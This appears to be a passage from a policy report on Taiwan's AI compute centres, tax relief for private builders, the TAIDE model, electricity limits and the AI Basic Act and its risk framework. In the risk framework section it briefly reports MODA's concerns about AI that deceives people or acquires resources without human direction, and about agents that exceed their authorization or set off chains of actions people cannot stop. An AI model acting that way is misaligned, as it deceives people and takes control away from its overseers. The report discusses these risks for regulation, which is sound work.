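The power figures for the public centres describe how much a building can supply, not the computers inside it. The NSTC expected public computing to reach 5.1 megawatts by the end of 2025. NCHC's *Realizing Sovereign AI under the New Ten Major AI Infrastructure Projects* (2025) gives a target of 23 megawatts by 2029 for the Tainan centre and Shalun together. Most of Shalun's 120 megawatts would therefore be left for companies that install their own machines there.

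Foxconn (2025) announced its centre with Nvidia on 19 May 2025 and promised computing power for industry, government and universities. TSMC planned to use it for research, and the NSTC was to give Taiwanese researchers access. The full plan is for 100 megawatts, a figure repeated in PR Times' *Foxconn's Visionbay.ai Partners with NVIDIA to Drive AI Agent Ecosystem* (2026). Foxconn's chairman, Young Liu, said at the time that the company would build the centre in stages because power was scarce in Taiwan.

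In November 2025 Foxconn said the centre's first 27 megawatts would cost US$1.4 billion and be ready by the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Foxconn Nvidia US$1.4 billion Taiwan supercomputing cluster to be ready*. Around the middle of 2026 NVIDIA still described the centre as under construction. Chuang's *Taiwan turns to Stargate playbook* gives 2027 as the date for more than 10,000 chips. Visionbay.ai's smaller cluster has already opened, with customers for over 90 per cent of its capacity at the time, according to Focus Taiwan's *Hon Hai subsidiary begins commercial operations of 5MW AI cluster*.

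MODA's own computing pool for small firms is much smaller. It began with 40 chips, and the ministry aimed for 140 by the end of 2026. The pool has helped 64 firms develop 88 models in fields such as medicine, manufacturing and finance. For 2025, MODA planned to hand out 163,000 chip-hours, equivalent to about 19 chips running all year. This is enough to adapt an existing model or test a product, but not to train a large model from scratch.

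### Tax relief for private centres

To address this shortage, MODA wants private companies to build the centres. In its February evaluation, the ministry argued that if Taiwan relied only on government investment, the annual budget cycle and slow administration would leave it behind in a global race. Chuang (2026) adds in *Taiwan eases investment rules for AI center infrastructure projects* that a government can't easily make a profit from running such centres.

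On 30 March 2026 the finance ministry added AI computing to the "major public works" that qualify for tax relief, the National Development Council (2026) reported. On 15 April MODA invited companies to build, own and operate centres on these terms. An applicant must invest more than NT$300 million, excluding land, and provide at least 15 petaflops (quadrillion calculations per second) at 32-bit precision. About 220 Nvidia H100 chips would be enough. The company must also supply the site, follow the Cyber Security Management Act, keep off-site backups, and give government agencies and researchers part of its computing power free or at a discount.

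In return, the company can claim a five-year exemption from corporate income tax, although a 12 per cent minimum tax still applies. It can also deduct part of its equipment costs from its tax bill and pay less property tax. Companies that buy its shares and hold them for four years get a tax credit of up to 20 per cent of the price.

MODA estimated that over ten years, one NT$1 billion centre would lose the state NT$118 million in tax and bring in NT$122 million from the extra economic activity, a net gain of about NT$4 million. Building a comparable public centre would cost the state NT$1.36 billion.

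That small gain depends on two generous assumptions. MODA assumed each centre would add about 170 jobs across the economy, and income tax from those jobs provides half of the gain. One applicant has said its centre needs about 15 people on site, so nearly all of the 170 jobs would have to be created outside the centre.

MODA also assumed that the company would not have built the centre without the tax relief, but Foxconn announced its centre ten months before the relief existed. If a company would have built its centre anyway, the state loses the tax and gains only the free computing power. That may still be a reasonable purchase, but MODA should then compare the lost tax with the price of renting the same chips.

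Three companies applied in the first round, and MODA aimed to sign contracts by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *3業者申請AI算力中心BOO案 數發部預計7月辦公聽會* (2026). By late July, two applications, together worth nearly NT$43 billion, were moving ahead, according to CNA's *AI算力中心BOO案 首波2業者申請共投資近430億* (2026).

MODA held public hearings on both. Visionbay.ai wants the relief for its 27-megawatt Kaohsiung centre, in a converted steel plant. MODA's *「徵求民間自行規劃申請參與AI算力中心BOO案」公聽會會議紀錄* (2026) records a neighbourhood chief asking how much water the centre would use, what would happen in a fire, and whether the state power company, Taipower, had promised in writing that homes would not lose power. Visionbay.ai replied that Taipower had approved the supply, that the centre would draw industrial power on a separate line, and that it needed only about 80 tonnes of water because its coolant circulates. MODA said the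 company's promises would go into the contract, with penalties for breaking them.

The other applicant belongs to the server maker Gigabyte and plans a 1.1-megawatt centre in Tucheng, near Taipei. It offered 25 per cent of its computing power free. A member of the public asked who would distribute that share, and MODA replied that it was still working this out, according to its *「徵求民間自行規劃申請參與AI算力中心BOO案」公聽會工作會議紀錄* (2026). Another asked how the government would keep Chinese users out. MODA said only that it would take the question into account in its later rules.

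Expectations for the scheme seem to have fallen. In June MODA's current minister, Lin Yi-jing, predicted more than NT$100 billion in investment and over 20,000 chips by the end of the year, according to CNA's *林宜敬：AI算力中心BOO案 估年底投資金額超過千億* (2026). On 1 September Lin spoke of more than 10,000 chips within a year, possibly many more.

### TAIDE and the training corpus

The NSTC started its own language model, TAIDE (Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine), in 2023 and released the first versions in April 2024. Its developers took Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and trained it further on traditional Chinese text, including news reports, court judgments and parliamentary records. The version based on Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 43 billion tokens of such text (a token is a short piece of text, in Chinese often one or two characters). A 2025 version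 with 12 billion parameters is based on Google's Gemma 3 instead.

TAIDE can summarize, translate and draft letters. It is small enough to run on a single good graphics card, so an agency can use it on documents that must not leave the building. Anyone can download the model, but users have to accept both TAIDE's licence and that of its American base model.

The extra training for the Llama 3 version took about 2,300 H100 GPU-hours. Meta reported 1.3 million for the base model, so Taiwan supplied less than 0.2 per cent of the computing. This is a sensible way to spend a small budget, and it gives Taiwan a model that covers its laws and vocabulary. But further training can only partly overwrite what the base model learned from Chinese websites.

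MODA's Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus is meant to provide more local text. It gathers material whose owners allow its use for training, so developers do not have to negotiate with each owner. In July 2026 the corpus gained 20 million tokens in Hakka, the language of one of Taiwan's largest minorities. That is less than 0.05 per cent of TAIDE's training text, but written Hakka is scarce, and commercial developers have little reason to collect it.

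In September 2026 MODA called for authors and organizations to donate works. Donations avoid copyright disputes, but publishers have less reason to donate more valuable archives. At the Tucheng hearing, MODA's officials said that companies were ahead of the government on computing and that the government would instead contribute data, though privacy and copyright law still made this difficult.

### Electricity, Nvidia and scale

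Taiwan closed its last nuclear reactor, at the Maanshan plant, on 17 May 2025, two days before Foxconn announced its centre. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. In August 2025 most voters in a referendum supported restarting Maanshan, but too few took part for the result to count. Taipower has since judged a restart feasible, and in July 2026 the KMT was pushing for another referendum.

The AI projects would use little of the national supply. The Tainan centre, Shalun and Foxconn's full 100 megawatts add up to 235 megawatts, about a quarter of what the closed reactor produced. The difficulty is getting power to a particular site. Data centres in the north are limited to 5 megawatts each, which helps explain why the big projects are in the south. Even the small Tucheng centre worried a local councillor's aide, who said the industrial zone had recently lost power twice. The company answered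 that it would use only 1.4 per cent of the local substation's capacity.

Lin said in September that electricity "should not be a problem", but companies that have promised to cut their emissions may disagree. An executive warned that a lack of low-carbon power could deter investment in AI data centres, according to a report that appeared alongside Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet approves 2027 budget proposal, defense spending at 3.01% of GDP* (2026).

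The programme also depends heavily on Nvidia. At the Tainan opening, Lai said that Taiwan could not rely indefinitely on systems specified by foreign manufacturers, and urged local firms to design their own chips and networks. The supercomputer in the new building runs on Nvidia chips, as do both of Visionbay.ai's projects. Nvidia also owns Taipei-1, a supercomputer in Kaohsiung that it shares with Taiwanese researchers free of charge until February 2027, though access is narrow. The Ministry of Economic Affairs' *經濟部與NVIDIA「Taipei-1」第六次徵案申請須知* limits the sixth call to about six teams and requires a team on the main system to use 16 machines at once for a full six weeks. Local control of the buildings protects data and keeps services running if an undersea cable breaks, but Taiwan is still exposed to changes in Nvidia's prices or American export rules.

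The scale is modest too. Yennun Huang, by then out of office, complained in August 2026 that Taiwan had about 30,000 of these chips against Japan's 40,000, while South Korea planned to buy 260,000 by 2030, according to Focus Taiwan's *MODA project aims to boost private investment in computing power* (2026). By these figures, Taiwan has more chips per person than Japan, since it has less than a fifth of Japan's population. But Elon Musk's xAI alone had about 200,000 Nvidia chips at its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2025, more than six times Huang's figure for all of Taiwan.

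Lin replied that South Korea's purchases did not mean Taiwan was falling behind, and that a government that bought all the computing power and gave it away would distort the market. The market argument is reasonable for companies, since Visionbay.ai filled its first cluster with customers. It is weaker for a university or a Hakka language project, which may never be able to pay a commercial price and so depends heavily on how MODA allocates the free computing power.

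## The AI Basic Act: passage, contents and application

In Taiwanese law, a basic act sets the principles for a field of policy and directs the government to write or revise the detailed rules. Those rules are ordinary statutes and regulations, which create most of the legal duties of companies and citizens. A basic act does not override them. Taiwan's general law on legislation puts a specific statute ahead of a general one and makes no exception for basic acts, as the copyright scholar Chang Chung-hsin (2026) points out in *人工智慧基本法與智慧財產權之保護*.

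The AI Basic Act's 20 articles address the government rather than companies, and they contain no fines or other penalties. The government therefore cannot use the Act to punish a company that sells a discriminatory AI system, though the company may be breaking another law.

### From the first bill to the vote

The legislator Jason Hsu and 20 colleagues proposed the first AI bill in May 2019, and the Taiwan People's Party followed with its own in September 2022. The NSTC, a cabinet agency, published a draft on 15 July 2024, according to MODA's *Legislative Yuan Passes Artificial Intelligence Fundamental Act in Third Reading*. On 26 February 2025 the cabinet handed the bill to MODA because the bill raised questions of national security and high-risk AI, and MODA already dealt with AI risk and data governance.

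Parliamentary hearings on the competing bills began in April. The cabinet approved its version on 28 August, parliament passed the Act on 23 December, and President Lai promulgated it on 14 January 2026, when it took effect.

According to K&L Gates' *New Development* (2025), the cabinet's version differed only slightly from the NSTC's draft. It created no new AI agency, made national security a ground for restricting AI, and exempted research from the rules on liability.

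The cabinet's draft named no central authority, which is normal for a basic act. The KMT and the Taiwan People's Party used their parliamentary majority to name the NSTC over the DPP's objections, as Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025) reported. The NSTC is therefore in charge of a law that MODA steered through parliament, while MODA writes the law's most important technical document, the risk framework.

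Opposition legislators also insisted on a national strategy committee, although the cabinet had argued that existing meetings between ministries could handle an AI emergency. The rule that favours innovation when regulations conflict also came from the opposition, mainly the KMT legislator Ko Ju-chun.

The final law gives agencies two years to revise their rules. TIPLO's *Taiwan moves toward becoming an AI Island* (2025), an article-by-article summary of the cabinet's draft, mentions a review but no deadline. Article 10 of the draft let the government set standards for verifying and tracing AI decisions so that people could check and control them. The enacted law has no such article, only general principles of human oversight and accountability. Legislators also left out a proposal to make protecting intellectual property a guiding principle.

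### What the Act requires, and of whom

Article 3 defines AI as a system that can operate autonomously and that, through input or sensing, uses machine learning and algorithms to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that affect a physical or virtual environment. Read literally, this excludes a program that follows only rules written by hand, so the Act would not cover a welfare office that used such a program to reject applicants.

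Article 4 lists seven principles for the government to follow when it promotes AI:

- sustainability, including social fairness and care for the environment
- respect for people's autonomy, with room for human oversight
- privacy and careful handling of data
- protection against attacks and failures
- transparency, so that people can judge the risks of what a system produces
- fairness to all groups of people
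- accountability, both within organizations and towards society

Some of these principles are specific. The privacy principle, for example, requires agencies to minimise the use of personal data, and the transparency principle calls for suitable disclosure or labelling of AI output. Others are looser, such as the fairness principle, under which developers should avoid bias "as far as possible".

The later articles assign the work. The table follows the official text, *人工智慧基本法* (2026).

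| Article | Duty | Who carries it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Decide which products are high-risk and must carry warnings | Central sectoral authorities, after consulting MODA |
| 6 | Coordinate AI policy and adopt national AI guidelines | A committee under the premier, with the NSTC as its secretariat |
| 15 | Protect labour rights, narrow skills gaps and help people who lose their jobs to AI find work | The government as a whole |
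| 16 | Write a risk classification framework | MODA |
| 16 | Write risk-based rules for each field, as needed | Sectoral authorities |
| 17 | Settle liability for high-risk uses and set up remedies, compensation or insurance | The government as a whole |
| 18 | Revise rules that conflict with the Act and fill gaps by January 2028 | Each agency, for its own rules |
| 19 | Assess the risks of the government's own AI use, and adopt rules or internal controls | Agencies that use AI |

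Article 5 also requires the government to prevent uses of AI that harm people's lives, bodies, freedom or property, that damage social order, national security or the environment, or that break laws on matters such as discrimination and false advertising. Under Article 16, sectoral authorities must restrict or ban such uses, but only through powers that other laws give them.

Article 11 is the Act's most disputed provision. Under it, when rules that affect AI development conflict with other rules, officials should prefer the interpretation that promotes new technology and services, as long as it respects the Act's seven principles. Chang considers the National Central Library, which by law holds every master's and doctoral thesis, including those whose authors have refused to publish them, and asks whether Article 11 would let it train a language model on those theses. Chang thinks not, because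 this would violate the Act's principles and the more specific copyright law would prevail anyway. If so, the preference for innovation matters only where existing law is unclear.

The same article directs the government to "provide" fair use, the doctrine that lets people use copyrighted work without permission in some cases. Chang objects that ministries cannot do this, because parliament defines fair use and the courts apply it.

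Article 17 exempts research from its liability rules until someone uses the result. A hospital's research team can therefore train and test a diagnostic model on old scans without falling under those rules. The exemption ends once the team tries the model on real patients or a company sells it.

Until agencies revise their rules, Article 18 requires the central authority for each field to work with the NSTC to interpret the Act and fill any gaps. The article sets no consequence for an agency that misses the deadline.

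### MODA's risk framework

MODA issued its risk framework, *人工智慧風險分類框架* (2026), on 7 July 2026. According to MODA's *AI Risk Taxonomy and Assessment Framework*, it gives sectoral authorities a working method, and they are to turn the results into binding rules for their own fields. The framework does not cover military uses, which remain under defence law.

An authority first lists the ways its industry uses or plans to use AI. It then checks each use against 20 risk types, assesses how serious the harm could be, and decides how to respond.

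The list has three groups. The first has eight types of technical flaw, such as security holes, opaque decisions and discrimination. The second has six types that concern use after release, including fraud with deepfakes and excessive reliance on AI. The third has six that concern society and the environment, from job losses to election manipulation.

Two of the entries go beyond the usual concerns about privacy and bias. One covers dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people, acquiring resources without human direction, or developing new abilities. The other covers AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with outside tools. MODA warns that an agent may drift from its instructions and access systems without authorization, and that several agents may set off a chain reaction that people can't stop in time.

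The framework is better suited to agents than to dangerous capabilities. The financial regulator can assess an agent that trades for a bank because it regulates banks. But dangerous capabilities belong to a general-purpose model, which may serve banks, hospitals and schools, and the framework does not specify which authority should assess the model itself.

When authorities assess how serious a risk is, they must ignore existing laws and safeguards and consider what the AI application could do by its nature, whether or not it has harmed anyone yet. If it could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment, they must classify it as high-risk. They consider existing safeguards only at the last step. An authority therefore cannot keep a dangerous use off the high-risk list merely because a law already covers it. However, the list could become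 very long, since even a medical system with excellent safeguards would be high-risk.

Suppose that employers use an AI tool to score job applicants' résumés, and the Ministry of Labor puts the tool through the framework.

1. **Inventory.** The ministry records what the tool does, which AI technique and data it uses, and whom it affects: the software company, the employers and the applicants.
2. **Identification.** The ministry goes through all 20 types. It would probably mark discrimination, opaque decisions, misuse of personal data and excessive reliance on AI.
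3. **Assessment.** Ignoring the existing ban on discrimination in employment, the ministry asks whether the tool could do serious harm. The framework's own examples of serious harm to basic rights include systematic unequal treatment in recruitment, so the tool would almost certainly be high-risk.
4. **Response.** The ministry now counts the Employment Service Act, which bans discrimination, and the Personal Data Protection Act. It might rate their coverage as partial, because rejected applicants can rarely see how the tool scored them. It could then require employers to disclose the tool, have an outside body audit it, or offer applicants a way to appeal. As the tool is high-risk, the ministry also has to require a warning and settle who is liable.

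Until the ministry writes such rules, an employer that uses the tool has only its existing duties. The framework also directs authorities to weigh what society loses by not using AI, so the ministry could choose a voluntary industry code for anything beyond the warning and the rules on liability.

### What the government has done so far

In February 2026 MODA published a handbook on AI for public agencies, revised after a year's trial, according to a notice from Southern Taiwan University of Science and Technology. Impact assessments on children, human rights and gender followed in March. In a resolution attached to the Act, parliament had asked for these assessments within three months.

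For the human rights assessment, *AI 應用發展人權影響評估報告* (2026), MODA asked experts and officials to score 18 possible harms from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact, then multiplied the two scores. It received 38 usable replies. Cyberattacks made easier by AI ranked first, with 19.11 out of 25, followed by illegal or harmful content and deepfakes. Decisions without human review or a way to appeal ranked sixth, with 17.16, and biased or discriminatory systems ranked fourteenth, with 14.87.

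The ranking shows what this group worried about in early 2026, but it is a poor guide to how common each harm is. Officials wrote the first draft of the report in four days, and MODA admits that it had no time to include first-hand accounts from the people most affected and that its experts may not fully represent disadvantaged groups. Discrimination might well have ranked higher if more people who suffer it had replied.

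On 21 May the cabinet announced the strategy committee. Premier Cho told agencies to finish assessing the risks of their own AI use by July and to put internal controls in place within a year, the Taipei Times reported. Cho chaired the committee's first meeting on 23 June. The committee chose education, health care, finance and justice as the fields in which to demonstrate sovereign AI, according to CNA. It had not yet produced the national AI guidelines, which the NSTC is drafting. Cho asked the members for advice on them, SETN reported.

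Sectoral rules are at an early stage. On 10 June the broadcasting regulator issued non-binding guidelines advising news organizations to disclose AI-generated content clearly and consistently, according to Focus Taiwan's *Broadcast media regulator issues guidelines on AI-generated content* (2026). Before the Act took effect, other ministries were working on bills about health insurance data and the sharing of government data.

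In September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development of the most advanced models, the cabinet said it would keep promoting AI. The NSTC's deputy minister said the government would take two years from the Act's passage to build its risk management and data governance systems (謝, 2026, *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢*). Most of the binding rules may therefore arrive close to the deadline.

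### The dispute over a law without penalties

Supporters of a light law argue that the technology changes too quickly for detailed statutes and heavy rules would hold back an industry Taiwan depends on. Ko, who led the campaign for the Act, wanted clearer rules for fields such as self-driving vehicles and called the Act's passage only a beginning, according to TVBS News.

The risk framework gives some support to the argument about speed. The March assessments used a list of 18 risk types. By July, without needing a vote in parliament, MODA had added AI agents that exceed their authority and the use of AI to manipulate public opinion and democratic decisions. If the list had been part of the statute, changing it could have taken years.

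But a flexible list of risks can coexist with firm duties for companies. In February, MODA consulted experts, including members of civil society and human rights groups, who were concerned about what happens to people whom AI systems wrongly reject. They cited the Netherlands, where a childcare benefits algorithm treated certain groups unfairly. They warned that human review is often a formality because the case is practically decided once the algorithm flags it. Some wanted developers to test for unequal effects before release. MODA recorded these proposals for further study but did not commit to them.

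The government replies that the Act leaves no legal vacuum, because the constitution, the Personal Data Protection Act and employment law apply to decisions made with AI as they do to any other. This is correct, and it rebuts the claim that companies can now do as they like, but these laws do not help much with detecting discrimination. A rejected applicant sees only one rejection, while the discrimination shows up across thousands of applications that only the employer or the software company can examine. Higher fines alone would not solve this problem. A duty to test the system and disclose the results would do more, and sectoral authorities could impose one if their own laws allow it.

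Chang thinks the Act's greatest defect is that it does not state what basic rights people have when others develop and use AI, and considers the lack of penalties a lesser flaw. The Act gives an applicant no right to an explanation or to human review. Later statutes could grant such rights, but under Article 16 sectoral authorities are to write rules only where they see a need.

The Act also leaves much of the protection of workers unsettled. Article 15 promises help to people who lose their jobs to AI, but it gives employees no right to be consulted before an employer introduces a system that tracks their attendance, reads their messages or sets their shifts. MODA's human rights assessment lists all of these uses. The government again answers that existing labour law applies. That law may well cover dismissal and working hours, but most of it was written before software could monitor a whole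 workforce continuously.

The European Union and South Korea have gone further and placed duties directly on companies, with fines for breaking them. The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets safety duties for others according to risk. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 with a grace period before fines. Like Taiwan, South Korea still has to coordinate its ministries. In November 2026, the vice-chair of its national AI committee promised common guidance for ministries that write their own AI laws, the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times reported.
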